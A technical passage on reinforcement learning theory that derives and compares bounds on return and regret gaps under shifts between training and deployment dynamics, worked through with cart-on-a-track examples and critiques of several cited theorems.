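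One version of the formula, for the optimal value function, requires no assumptions about the policy. Zhou and colleagues, who credit it to earlier work, let K be the Lipschitz constant of the kernel under any one fixed action. Asadi and colleagues prove the same result using value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. In each round, the slope of Q for a given action is at most L_r plus γK times the slope in the previous round. Neither taking the maximum over actions nor averaging over them can increase the slope, so the rounds build up the same geometric series. The proof does not cover Boltzmann softmax, which weights actions by the exponential of their value, because the Lipschitz constant they can guarantee for it is above 1 whenever there is more than one action.

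This version covers optimal policies that jump abruptly between actions, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise, but it can overestimate the slope. With the free motor and reward −|s|, the optimal value function is −|s|, which has slope 1, while the formula with K = 0.8 gives 4.17.

In some environments no reasonable L_V exists. Fan and Ramadge (2020) argue in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that value functions are generally unlikely to be Lipschitz. Their example is a robot at the boundary between stability and instability, where a small push on a leg can make it fall and collect many negative rewards. The states on either side are almost identical, but their values are far apart. They add that the Lipschitz assumption is hard to verify in practice and that the constant can be very large even where it exists. The walking robots described earlier, which collapse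 under a load or slip on oil, are this kind of system.

### The value-error theorem and the tilted cart

Substituting the formula for L_V into the discounted bound gives the value-error theorem of Asadi and colleagues. It concerns two environments with the same reward function, a single action and kernels at most Δ apart in W1, and it states that for every starting state

|V(s) − V†(s)| ≤ γ · L_r · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK̄)),

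where K̄ is the smaller of the two environments' Lipschitz constants. Restricting the theorem to one action is less of a limitation than it sounds, because a fixed policy leaves the agent no choice, and K can absorb the policy's reactions. The proof takes a different route from the identity. Asadi and colleagues first bound how far apart the two state distributions can be after n steps, then multiply by the slope of the reward and sum over n. They may use the smaller constant because the n-step argument works with either environment's dynamics, just as the identity works with either environment's value function.

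As printed, the theorem requires K̄ < 1/2, which would exclude the cart. But the sums in the proof converge whenever γK̄ < 1, so the result holds more widely.

Take the idle cart on the tilted track with γ = 0.95, a start on the mark and a reward of −|s|. (Leaving out the constant 1 in the earlier reward changes nothing, since it adds the same amount to both returns.) Then L_r is 1, K is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, so

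L_V = 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 1/0.24 = 4.17,

and the bound is 0.95 × 4.17 × 0.1/0.05 = 7.92.

The actual loss is easy to compute. In training the cart stays on the mark and its return is 0. In deployment its position after t steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^t), so its discounted return is

−0.5 × (1/0.05 − 1/0.24) = −0.5 × (20 − 4.17) = −7.92.

The bound equals the loss here because both inequalities that could have made it loose hold with equality. The W1 distance is 0.1 at every state, so using the worst state's distance does not loosen the bound. The tilt also pushes the cart in the direction that lowers its value fastest at every step, so the expected value drops by the full L_V × 0.1. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is tight with essentially this example, a linear deterministic environment whose copy adds a constant offset. The formula therefore cannot be improved in general without further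 assumptions.

The result is very different for the deployed cart that closes 30% of its distance to the mark at each step. On a track reaching 5 m to either side, ε was 0.5 for this cart. The smaller constant is now the deployment environment's 0.7, so L_V is 2.99 and the bound is 28.4, although a cart that starts on the mark loses no return.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, avoid this kind of slack by stopping one step earlier in the argument. They apply duality to each term of the identity but keep the average over the states that the policy visits in the real environment:

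|J − J†| ≤ γ · L_V · E†[ Σ_t γ^t · W1(p†(· | s_t, a_t), p(· | s_t, a_t)) ].

For the cart that never leaves the mark, every W1 in this sum is 0, so the bound is also 0. The sum has the form of a discounted return, with the one-step W1 error as the reward. Dann and colleagues use this to bound the gap for all policies at once. They define an "Error-MDP", which has the real dynamics and uses the simulator's one-step error as the reward. If the return in the Error-MDP is at most G for every policy, no policy's return gap exceeds γ · L_V · G. On the 5 m track, the highest return in the Error-MDP comes from holding the cart at one end, where the two environments differ most. This version of the bound has less slack, but finding the highest return requires one-step errors in the real environment, which may not be available before deployment.

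### A bound on the size of the change and not its sign

Return can also rise. If the idle cart starts at −5, far to the left of the mark, and the same tilt pushes it right by an extra 0.1 m per step, its undiscounted return over ten steps is −22.32 in training and −19.55 in deployment. The tilt raises the return by 2.77, exactly as much as it lowered the return of the cart that started on the mark. In both cases, every push moves the cart along a linear part of its value function, toward lower values when it starts on the mark and toward higher values when it starts at −5.

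Whether the shift raises or lowers the return can even depend on how many steps are counted. The cart that starts at −5 crosses the mark after about eleven steps and then settles at 0.5, where the tilt lowers its reward. With γ = 0.95 and no fixed horizon, its return is −20.83 in training and −22.05 in deployment, so the early gain has become a small loss of 1.22. The bound is still 7.92. An engineer can use it to find the largest possible loss, but not to predict whether there will be a loss at all.

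### From return gap to deployment regret

Deployment regret brings in a second policy, the best one for deployment, which may be unknown. For the policy that is optimal in training, the split introduced earlier gives

regret = (best return in deployment − best return in training) + (the policy's return in training − its return in deployment).

The second bracket is a return gap, which the discounted bound already covers. For the first, Zhou and colleagues bound the change in the optimal value function. They credit both this theorem and the regret theorem that follows to earlier work. Müller studied how the value function of a Markov decision process depends on its transition probabilities in 1997. Zhou and colleagues aim to use a single method of proof for discounted and long-run average rewards.

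Let M be the largest difference between V*† and V* at any state. Each optimal value is a maximum over actions, and two maxima differ by at most the largest difference for any single action. For a single action, the difference in discounted next value has two parts:

γ(E_{p†}[V*†] − E_p[V*]) = γ · E_{p†}[V*† − V*] + γ(E_{p†}[V*] − E_p[V*]).

The first part is at most γM and the second at most γ · L_V · ε. So M ≤ γM + γ · L_V · ε, and solving for M gives

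M ≤ γ · L_V · ε/(1 − γ).

Both brackets have the same bound, so the regret is at most twice as large:

regret ≤ 2γ · L_V · ε/(1 − γ).

The doubling covers the case where the simulator overrates the policy that the agent picks and underrates the one it rejects. Suppose an engineer uses simulation to choose between two cart tracks, each with an idle cart that starts on the mark. Track A is level in simulation and tilted in reality. Track B is the reverse, and it gives an extra reward of 7.90 at the start.

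| Track | Return in simulation | Return in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −7.92 |
| B | −0.02 | 7.90 |

The engineer chooses A by a margin of 0.02 and loses 15.82, almost exactly twice 7.92.

If the rewards also differ, Zhou and colleagues add 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward for any state and action. The term applies to Cliff Walking because, with 10% random actions in training, the expected reward for deliberately stepping off the cliff is 7.4 points higher than in deployment. At γ = 0.95, this term alone comes to 297. As with the kernel distance on that grid, the largest difference comes from an action that no sensible policy would take.

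### Three versions of the regret bound

The bound just derived is the last and simplest of the three in Zhou and colleagues' regret theorem. All three use the value-weighted discrepancy in place of L_V · ε, and they differ in whether the value function in that discrepancy is V*, V*† or both.

An example shows how much the choice matters. The cart again has the free motor, on a track that reaches 5 m to either side. The policy a = −0.8s is optimal in training, but on the tilted track it overshoots to 0.1 at every step. The best deployment policy subtracts another 0.1 from the action and reaches the mark exactly, so the training policy's regret is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 from any start. Both optimal value functions are −|s|, so the value-weighted discrepancy is 0.1 with either one.

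| Value function in the discrepancy | Factor | At γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.99 | Bound for the cart (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*† only | 2γ/(1 − γ)² | 760 | 19,800 | 76 |
| V*† and V* | γ/(1 − γ) for each | 19 for each | 99 for each | 3.8 |
| V* only | 2γ/(1 − γ) | 38 | 198 | 3.8 |

The first bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the return gap of a policy trained in p involves V*, the policy's value function in p. Zhou and colleagues remove V* from the result by replacing it with V*†, which introduces an error of up to twice the largest difference between the two functions. That difference already contains one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and summing it over all future steps multiplies it by another.

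The worse bound is sometimes the only usable one, because it requires smoothness only in deployment. Zhou and colleagues need it when they learn a model from data by dividing the state space into cells. Such a model jumps at the cell borders, so its value function has no finite Lipschitz constant. The third bound suits the opposite case, a smooth simulator of a world that isn't smooth. This is common in robotics, where simulators may soften the contact between a foot and the floor. The middle bound can be tighter than the third when V*† is smoother than V*, which Zhou and colleagues consider usual in their setting.

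The power of 1/(1 − γ) also determines which bounds carry over to tasks without discounting. In some tasks with no natural end and no reason to prefer early rewards, the goal is the long-run average reward per step. Multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives this average. When the bounds are scaled the same way, the second and third stay finite in the limit, but the first grows without limit.

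For this step Zhou and colleagues require a compact state space, such as a track of finite length that includes its ends, and one constant L that bounds the slope of the discounted optimal value functions in both environments for every γ close to 1. If the kernel constant K is below 1, L = L_r/(1 − K) works. Requiring K < 1 is stricter than requiring γK < 1, because as γ approaches 1 only the dynamics make old differences fade. The regret per step is then at most 2Lε. Letting γ approach 1 in the bound on the return gap gives Lε per step, which for the idle cart is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the tilted cart does settle exactly 0.5 m from the mark.

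Their alternative is a *minorisation condition*, which requires that, whatever the current state and action, the next state is drawn from the same fixed distribution with probability at least c. When this happens, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. One of the resulting regret bounds contains a factor of 2/c, so it is weak when c is small. A cart without noise fails the condition for every c > 0, because two different positions lead with certainty to two different next positions.

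### The bound in total variation

All of these arguments used duality at one point only, to bound the difference in expected next value. The total variation inequality, which uses the range of the value function instead of its slope, can take its place. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the values span at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), and summing over steps as before gives

|J − J†| ≤ 2γ · R_max/(1 − γ)² × (largest total variation distance over states and actions).

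Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) prove this bound another way in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*. They describe a policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state, and show that a total variation shift of size δ in the kernel can change these shares by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) in total. Multiplying by the largest reward and the effective length of the episode, 1/(1 − γ), gives the bound. Dann and colleagues state a version with R_max/(1 − γ)², about half as large, because their rewards span half the range, from 0 to R_max.

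At a typical discount factor of γ = 0.99, the coefficient is 19,800 times R_max. Hossain and colleagues obtain the same coefficient in a related bound on the effect of changing the policy, and they call that bound loose and use it only as a qualitative guide. Two returns can't differ by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the total variation bound improves on this limit only if the shift is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99.

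The tilted cart is far outside that range. On the 5 m track the rewards run from −5 to 0, so no return can change by more than 100. Without noise, the total variation distance is 1 and the total variation bound is 1,900. Even with a metre of noise in each step, which lowers the distance to 0.040, that bound is about 76, while the Wasserstein bound remains 7.92.

When disturbances are rare but large, the total variation bound is instead the tighter one. Suppose the reward is 1 on the mark and falls to 0 at a distance of one metre and beyond. In deployment, the cart has a 0.1% chance at each step of being thrown 30 m off. The total variation distance is 0.001, which gives a bound of 0.38. The kernel distance is 0.03 m, which gives a Wasserstein bound of 2.4. The Wasserstein bound is larger because it counts all 30 metres, although the lost return stops growing after the first few.

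At each step, the Wasserstein bound is L_V · ε, and the total variation bound is the range of the value function times the total variation distance. The Wasserstein bound is smaller when ε divided by the total variation distance is less than the range divided by L_V. The first ratio is roughly how far the displaced probability moves, and the second is how far a state would have to move down the steepest slope for its value to drop by the full range. In the last example they are 30 m and 4.8 m. For the noiseless tilt, the first ratio is only 0.1 m. If the value function has a jump, L_V is infinite and only the total variation bound can be used. Because the identity has a separate term for each transition, one can also use the smaller bound at each state, provided both the slope and the range are known.

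The Wasserstein bound appears to grow more slowly with the horizon than the total variation bound, because it contains 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square. Fan and Ramadge make this comparison for two results from 2019, a Lipschitz bound by Luo and colleagues and a total variation bound by Janner and colleagues. They warn that the Lipschitz bound only looks sharper, because a value function adds up future rewards and its Lipschitz constant can itself be of order 1/(1 − γ). When K = 1, the formula for L_V gives L_r/(1 − γ), so the Wasserstein bound is quadratic as well. A cart that keeps its position instead of rolling back towards the mark has K = 1. At γ = 0.95, the same tilt reduces its return by 38 instead of 7.92, and the loss again equals the bound.

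## How errors grow or fade over an episode

So far we have used the closed-loop Lipschitz constant K only to bound the slope of the value function, which sums up the rest of the episode. We can also follow the two state distributions forward from the first state, step by step. K then determines whether a small difference between the environments fades, adds up or multiplies.

### The distance after one more step

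Let w_t be the W1 distance between the states that a policy reaches after t transitions in deployment and in training. At the start, w_0 is W1(p0†, p0). After that,

w_{t+1} ≤ K · w_t + ε.

To prove this, we draw a deployment state x and a training state y jointly from the coupling that minimizes their average distance, which is then w_t. We place one cart at x and another at y, and add an imaginary third cart that starts at x but follows the training dynamics.

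The deployment cart and the imaginary cart start from the same state and can take the same action. Only their kernels differ, so some coupling keeps them at most ε apart on average after the step. The imaginary cart and the training cart follow the same dynamics from different states, so some coupling keeps them at most K · d(x, y) apart on average. By the triangle inequality, the deployment and training carts end up at most K · d(x, y) + ε apart on average. Averaging over x and y gives a bound of K · w_t + ε. This also bounds W1 after the step, because W1 is at most the average distance under any coupling.

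Applying the inequality n times gives

w_n ≤ K^n · w_0 + ε · (1 + K + K² + … + K^{n−1}).

Asadi and colleagues prove this for a common starting distribution, so that w_0 is 0, and for a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Their multi-step theorem concerns an agent that plans with a learned model by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. They represent random dynamics as a probability distribution over deterministic rules, and K is the largest Lipschitz constant among those rules. On a grid where a move sometimes slips sideways, the rules are "up", "right", "down" and "left", and K is 2 because an obstacle can stop one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves away, doubling the distance between them.

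A policy reacts to the state, so two carts in different places may receive different pushes. *Model Embedding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to this case and also lets the policy differ between the two environments. If the action distributions are at most ε_π apart, the error per step rises from ε to ε + K_m · ε_π, where K_m is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in state and action. Suppose an engineer compresses the idle cart's policy, and the compressed policy pushes 0.05 to the right at every step. On the tilted track, the error per step becomes 0.15, and the cart settles at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

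However, the growth factor in the lemma is wrong as printed. It is the product of K_m and the policy's Lipschitz constant, which leaves out the direct effect of the current state on the next one. The idle policy never reacts, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, and the lemma would limit the gap on the tilted track to 0.1 at every step. The real gap is 0.18 after two steps and approaches 0.5. The correct factor has to include both the state's direct effect on the next state and its effect through the action.

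### Three regimes

In this example, the cart's coefficient is K instead of 0.8, so that s′ = Ks + a, and the cart is idle. The table shows the effect of a constant kernel error of 0.1 per step separately from the effect of an initial error of 0.1 followed by identical dynamics. The bound is exact in every row.

| K | Kernel error, 10 steps | Kernel error, 50 steps | Initial error, 10 steps | Initial error, 50 steps |
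|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.000001 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 0.060 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 1.26 | 20.9 | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 116 | 0.26 | 11.7 |

When K is below 1, each step shrinks earlier differences, and the gap from the kernel error levels off at ε/(1 − K). At K = 1, they don't shrink, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. When K is above 1, the gap grows exponentially, and at K = 1.1 an initial error doubles about every seven steps.

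A more accurate simulator helps only to a limited extent in the exponential regime. With K = 1.1 and an error of 0.1 per step, a cart that starts on the mark reaches the end of a 5 m track on step 19. With an error of 0.01, it gets there on step 42, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the useful prediction by only 23 steps.

Someone who trains a policy inside a learned model can limit both K and the number of steps. Asadi and colleagues capped the weights of the neural networks that predicted the next state, which limits the networks' Lipschitz constants. For Cart Pole, where a cart balances a hinged pole, they trained 20 networks at each cap on 15,000 recorded transitions. They kept the network with the median validation error, trained a policy in it and tested the policy in the actual environment. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on both Cart Pole and a pendulum task.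 A plausible reason is that a very low cap prevents the network from matching the true dynamics, so ε rises as K falls.

The other remedy is to start many short simulated episodes from states recorded in the real environment. Fan and Ramadge show that these episodes require only βK < 1, where β is a smaller discount factor that sets their typical length. With β = 0.9, which gives episodes of about ten steps, K can be as high as 1.11.

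Experiments disagree about the best length for simulated stretches. Tan and colleagues found that learning the value function from stretches of two or five steps failed completely on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, although simulated data did help when they updated the policy. In *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021) compared stretches of one, five and ten steps on the same task, holding the total amount of simulated data constant, and concluded that single steps didn't produce varied enough data. But their simulator replayed recorded transitions and used the learned model only to predict how a different state or action would change the outcome, which kept the errors smaller. A deployed policy has no comparable remedy unless an operator can reset it.

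### How the policy changes K

If the cart's policy pushes in proportion to its position, with a = gs, the next position is (0.8 + g)s and K is |0.8 + g|. Changing the gain g can therefore move the same cart from one regime to another.

Fan and Ramadge give a general upper bound on K, which is the dynamics' Lipschitz constant in the state plus the dynamics' Lipschitz constant in the action times the policy's Lipschitz constant. For a policy with Gaussian noise, the policy's constant also covers how quickly the amount of noise changes from state to state. For the cart, the bound is 0.8 + |g|.

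| Policy | Behaviour | K | Upper bound on K |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.8s | reaches the mark in one step | 0 | 1.6 |
| a = 0 | rolls back slowly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a = 0.3s | pushes away from the mark | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| a = −1.9s | overshoots further each time | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The upper bound depends on the strength of the reaction but not its direction, so it is higher for the best controller in the table than for doing nothing. Calculating K for the dynamics and the policy together avoids this problem but requires knowing how they interact.

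Even the exact K can overstate the growth. For the overshooting policy, a tilt of 0.1 produces a gap of 5.5 m after 50 steps, while the recursion gives an upper bound of 116 m. The cart changes sides at each step, so each new displacement to the right partly cancels the accumulated effect of the earlier ones. An initial error has no later displacements to cancel it, so it grows to 11.7 m, exactly as the bound predicts.

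A change in the dynamics can also move a policy across the threshold. With a = −1.7s, K is 0.9 in training and the cart returns to the mark. If the deployed motor is 10% stronger, the next position is (0.8 − 1.87)s = −1.07s. A cart that starts 1 cm from the mark then swings farther from it on each step and reaches the end of the 5 m track on step 92. The kernel error is 0.17 times the distance from the mark, so it is only 0.17 cm where the cart starts.

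Fröhlich and colleagues used a similar linear system to study how a wrong motor strength in the model affects training. They calculated the policy gradient, whose sign determines whether the learning algorithm raises or lowers the gain, for both the true system and the model. Even small errors in the model could reverse the gradient's sign, so that the algorithm would change the gain in the wrong direction.

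Their correction method removes all of the model's error for a deterministic policy, given unlimited recorded data from that policy. For a policy with random actions, their bound on the remaining error grows as C^T over T steps, where C is √(L_f² + L_π²) and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. For a slightly noisy version of a = −0.8s, C is about 1.51, and C^50 is about 900 million. The bound grows this large even though the policy removes any difference in position within one step, apart from the noise, because the bound, like the upper bound on K, accounts for how strongly the policy reacts but not in which direction.

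### Policies that switch abruptly

Suppose the motor has only two settings, 0.4 to the left and 0.4 to the right, and the reward is −|s|. The best policy always pushes towards the mark. Two carts 1 cm to either side of the mark receive opposite pushes and land at −0.392 and 0.392. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.784, a factor of 39, and this factor increases without limit as the starting positions approach the mark. So K is infinite, and the forward recursion gives no bound after the first step.

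Even so, the two carts earn the same reward at every step, because they are always equally far from the mark. The value function is continuous there, and its slope is still at most 4.17 by the earlier formula, which uses the Lipschitz constant for one fixed push. The bound for the tilted track is therefore 7.92, the same as for the idle cart.

Where an optimal policy switches between two actions, both are worth the same, so the switch causes no jump in value. The regret bounds of Zhou and colleagues therefore still apply at such a switch. The forward route, which leads to the value-error theorem, cannot use this fact because it treats every separation of states as a possible loss in reward.

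The argument holds for an optimal policy, but a trained neural network is only approximately optimal. Suppose its value in training is within δ of the optimum at every state. The expected next value then differs between the two kernels by at most L_V · ε + δ, where L_V is the slope of the optimal value function. The bound on the return gap therefore increases by γδ/(1 − γ), or 19δ at γ = 0.95. If a policy switches in the wrong place, δ can be large, and then neither approach gives a useful result.

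### When γK reaches 1

The discounted bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γK), so it grows rapidly as γK approaches 1. For the tilted track at γ = 0.95, it rises from 38 at K = 1 to 760 at K = 1.05. At K = 1.1 the series diverges and the bound is infinite.

On an endless track, the idle cart's loss at K = 1.1 really is infinite. If the track ends 5 m from the mark on either side and the cart stops there, the loss is 54. Capping the gap at 5 m in the recursion gives the same number. The infinite bound was therefore a justified warning in this case, but it gave no estimate of the size of the loss.

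Fan and Ramadge have a separate theorem for dynamics that stretch distances slightly. It relies on bounded rewards and allows a Lipschitz constant in the state of almost 1 + (1 − γ), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.95. The theorem bounds the difference in return in one direction only, and the bound depends on the square root of the one-step error. At that γ, for a reward between 0 and 1 with slope 1 and a one-step error of 0.1, the first term of the bound alone is 349, although no return can exceed 20.

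They also suggest that a shorter sampling interval helps. For a body with a position and a velocity, K is 1 plus a term proportional to the interval, so if γ stays the same, γK falls below 1 when the interval is short enough. But with γ fixed at 0.95, an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds looks about two seconds ahead, while one that acts every 0.01 seconds looks only 0.2 seconds ahead. To keep the two-second horizon, γ has to rise to about 0.995. If positions are in metres and velocities in metres per second, γK is then 0.9999, compared with 0.9987 at the longer interval, so shortening the interval has not moved γK further below 1.

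### Ledges and contact

Suppose the idle cart's track has a ledge to the right of the mark. A cart that goes over the ledge stays where it lands and receives a reward of −5 at every step from then on. In training, the cart remains on the mark, and in deployment the track tilts by 0.1 as before.

| Position of the ledge | What happens in deployment | Loss at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m | the cart approaches 0.5 and never falls | 7.9 |
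| 0.45 m | the cart falls on step 11 | 59 |

The kernel distance is 0.1 in both rows. As with the robot on the verge of falling, the value jumps between almost identical states, so neither K nor L_V is finite. Physical contact creates similar jumps. A gripper that lands a few millimetres off target may knock an object away instead of grasping it, and a foot may either clear a step or catch on it.

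Noise makes such a break less sharp. If the landing position has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a drop in value of height D becomes a slope of at most about 0.4 · D/σ. With precise actuators, σ is small, so the slope is still very steep.

### Chaotic dynamics

A system can also be sensitive everywhere even if its dynamics have no jumps. For example, a cart could move around a circular track 1 m long so that each step doubles its distance from a fixed zero point, measured around the circle: s′ = 2s, minus any whole laps. Two carts that start a millionth of a metre apart are on opposite sides of the track after 19 steps. Such dynamics are called *chaotic* because small differences grow exponentially while the states stay within a bounded region.

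Let the reward be cos(2πs), which varies smoothly around the track. The value function is

V(s) = Σ_t γ^t · cos(2π · 2^t · s).

For γ of at least 1/2, this is a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope at any point. L_V is therefore infinite, even though the reward and the dynamics are both smooth.

A weaker guarantee still holds, that the difference in value between two states a small distance d apart is at most a constant times d^α, where α = ln(1/γ)/ln K. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and distances that double at each step (K = 2), α is only 0.074. Halving this bound requires states about 12,000 times closer together, because the weight of a reward takes 13.5 steps to halve, and distances double at each of them.

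But chaos in individual trajectories doesn't always change the average return. If the cart starts at a uniformly random point on the circle, its position stays uniformly random after every step, whatever constant offset is added to the dynamics. Training and deployment then have the same state distribution and the same average return. The forward recursion doesn't capture this either, because it allows the gap to double at every step.

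### Local and average constants

The recursion uses the largest possible stretch at every step. Suppose a cart spends a tenth of its time where distances grow by a factor of 1.1 and the rest where they shrink by a factor of 0.8. Over 50 steps, the worst-case bound multiplies a small initial error by 117, but the actual factor is 1.1^5 × 0.8^45, or about 0.00007. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run average of the logarithm of the stretch along a trajectory. It is about −0.19 for the cart, and a negative value means that small errors die out. On the circular track it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

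The direction of the difference also matters. In the earlier example of a body with a position and a velocity, with steps of 0.1 seconds and no forces, the one-step constant is 1.051. Compounding this over 500 steps gives a factor of about 70 billion, but the largest possible stretch over those steps is about 50, because the distance between two bodies with different velocities grows linearly. Measuring the stretch over many steps at once is therefore often far more informative than multiplying one-step constants.

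These smaller constants depend on where the agent goes, and a shift can send it elsewhere. Suppose the idle cart's track behaves as before within 0.4 m of the mark, but curves further out so that the distance between two positions grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. In training the cart stays on the mark, and every measurement along its path gives a constant of 0.8, which would predict a gap of at most 0.5 m under the tilt. In deployment the cart passes 0.4 m on step 8 and reaches the end of the track, 5 m away, on step 41.

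## The 2026 bound on the gap between training and deployment regret

The bounds so far treat the trained policy as fixed and account only for loss caused by the change of environment. A policy can also do badly in deployment because it trained on too few episodes, and its developer usually has only the training record to judge it by. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qian and colleagues account for both effects by bounding the difference between a policy's regret in deployment and an estimate of its regret from training episodes. Their bound has Wasserstein terms for the shift and statistical terms for the finite training.

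### Scoring a policy one action at a time

Qian and colleagues call an action *perfectly rational*, written a°, if it comes from a policy that maximises Q*†_h(s, a), the optimal action value in deployment at step h, for the current state. The *rational value loss* of any other action a is

Q*†_h(s, a°) − Q*†_h(s, a).

The *expected rational value risk* R(π) averages this loss over the states that policy π reaches at step h in deployment, and adds up the averages over the H steps:

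R(π) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E†_h[Q*†_h(s, a°) − Q*†_h(s, a)].

In the example of the idle cart on the tilted track, suppose the episode has ten steps and the motor can push freely in both directions. The best policy always reaches the mark in one step, so the loss from idling is the cart's distance from the mark one step later. The losses are 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, up to 0.433 at step nine. The loss at step ten is zero because no reward follows the last action. The losses add up to exactly the idle policy's deployment regret, 2.77.

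The equality follows from the *performance difference lemma*, though Qian and colleagues do not state the equality themselves. The lemma writes the difference in return between two policies in the same environment as a sum of one-step differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and adds that earlier analyses had used it implicitly. Kakade and Langford's version was for discounted rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the fixed-horizon version needed here.

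To derive the equality, run π in deployment and write the best achievable return from the first state, minus the rewards the policy collects, as

V*†_1(s_1) − Σ_h r_h = Σ_h [V*†_h(s_h) − r_h − V*†_{h+1}(s_{h+1})].

Every V*† on the right except the first cancels against its neighbour, and V*†_{H+1} is zero because the episode is over. Given s_h and a_h, the expected value of r_h + V*†_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) is Q*†_h(s_h, a_h). Taking expectations therefore turns the left side into the deployment regret and the right side into

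Σ_h E†_h[V*†_h(s) − Q*†_h(s, a)].

The regret equals R(π) when Q*†_h(s, a°) equals V*†_h(s), meaning the perfectly rational action is the best of all actions. This always holds if the policy class contains the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q*†. If the class is too restricted, R(π) compares the policy only with the best choice the class allows at each state, so it can be smaller than the regret.

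The equality also affects how to interpret the measure. Qian and colleagues describe their notion of rationality as "local and immediate" because it judges each move separately and does not require the agent to anticipate the future. But Q*† already includes all later rewards, so an action that strands the cart five steps later has a large loss when it is taken, even if it does no harm at first.

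### The estimate from training episodes

The deployment environment is unknown during training, so Qian and colleagues define an *empirical rational value risk* R̂(π) from T training episodes. It uses the training value function Q* and averages over the recorded states s_h^t, where t numbers the episode:

R̂(π) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_h [Q*_h(s_h^t, a°) − Q*_h(s_h^t, a)].

The *rational risk gap* is |R(π) − R̂(π)|. It resembles the regret gap, but R̂ is not the policy's training regret, even with unlimited data. The recorded states come from all the policies the agent used while learning, and the actions come from the policy under evaluation. The performance difference lemma requires both to come from the same policy.

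The idle cart has a training regret of zero, because it starts on the mark and stays there. Idling at distance d from the mark incurs a loss of 0.8d in training. If the positions recorded under earlier policies at steps two to nine were on average 0.5 m from the mark, R̂ for the idle policy would be 8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.2. The rational risk gap would then be |2.77 − 3.2| = 0.43, while the regret gap is 2.77. If the average distance were 0.433 m, the rational risk gap would be zero.

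The definition also leaves some doubt about what a° means in training. Qian and colleagues define it by deployment values and then use the same symbol in R̂. Taken literally, this would make the training loss negative wherever the best action differs between the environments. The delivery robot keeps to the corridor at the site where the ramp is better, so a° is the ramp, and the training loss would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The rational risk gap would then be 0.5 instead of 0.2, the regret gap. Reading a° in R̂ as the best action for training avoids this problem, and the proof works under either reading if the policy class is rich enough.

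Outside small grids nobody knows Q*, so Qian and colleagues offer a version of the bound that uses the agent's learned estimate Q̂ instead. If Q̂ is off by at most e, the bound grows by 2He. This version is of little use for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q̂, because its score is then zero however bad Q̂ is. Only e reflects the policy's quality in that case, and e is as hard to find as Q*.

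### Bounding the effect of the shift

Both R and R̂ contain two action values at each step, one for a° and one for the policy's own action. Qian and colleagues bound the change in each separately, which produces a factor of 2 in the final result. They split each change into two parts. The *extrinsic* part compares expected values in deployment with expected values in training, so it measures the shift. The *intrinsic* part compares the expected value in training with the average over the recorded episodes.

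Their Theorem 1 concerns the extrinsic part. At step h this is the largest value, over all policies π in the class, of

|E†_h[Q*†_h(s, π)] − E_h[Q*_h(s, π)]|,

where Q(s, π) is short for the value of the action that π takes in s. The states come from the trained policy in both expectations, in deployment for E†_h and in training for E_h. The states and the value function both change, so the proof inserts E_h[Q*†_h(s, π)] between the two terms and changes one thing at a time.

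Changing only the states leaves one function with two state distributions. If the function has Lipschitz constant L_s, duality limits the difference to L_s times the W1 distance between the distributions. At step one this distance is W1(p0†, p0). The theorem assumes that it grows by at most L_p · ε per step, where L_p is another constant, so the difference at step h is at most

L_s · W1(p0†, p0) + (h − 1) · L_s · L_p · ε.

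The two-part split used earlier for the discounted bound on the change in optimal value also bounds the effect of changing only the value function, this time working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, Q*†_H and Q*_H both equal the immediate reward, so their difference is zero. Each step back adds at most L_s · ε to the difference because of the change of kernel, so the difference at step h is at most (H − h) · L_s · ε.

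Adding both results over the whole episode gives

L_s · H · W1(p0†, p0) + (H(H − 1)/2) · L_s · (L_p + 1) · ε,

because the sums of h − 1 and of H − h over the H steps are both H(H − 1)/2. The theorem as stated has H² in place of H(H − 1)/2:

extrinsic gap ≤ L_s · H · W1(p0†, p0) + H² · L_s · (L_p + 1) · ε.

That is correct but more than twice as large as the proof requires. For ten steps the factor is 100 instead of 45.

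### The terms for finite training

Theorem 3 doubles these coefficients and adds three terms for the intrinsic part. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂| ≤ 2L_s · H · W1(p0†, p0) + 2H² · L_s · (L_p + 1) · ε + 2L_Π · H · √(2 ln|A|) + 4 Σ_h ℜ̂_h + 6H² · √(ln(4H/δ)/(2T)).

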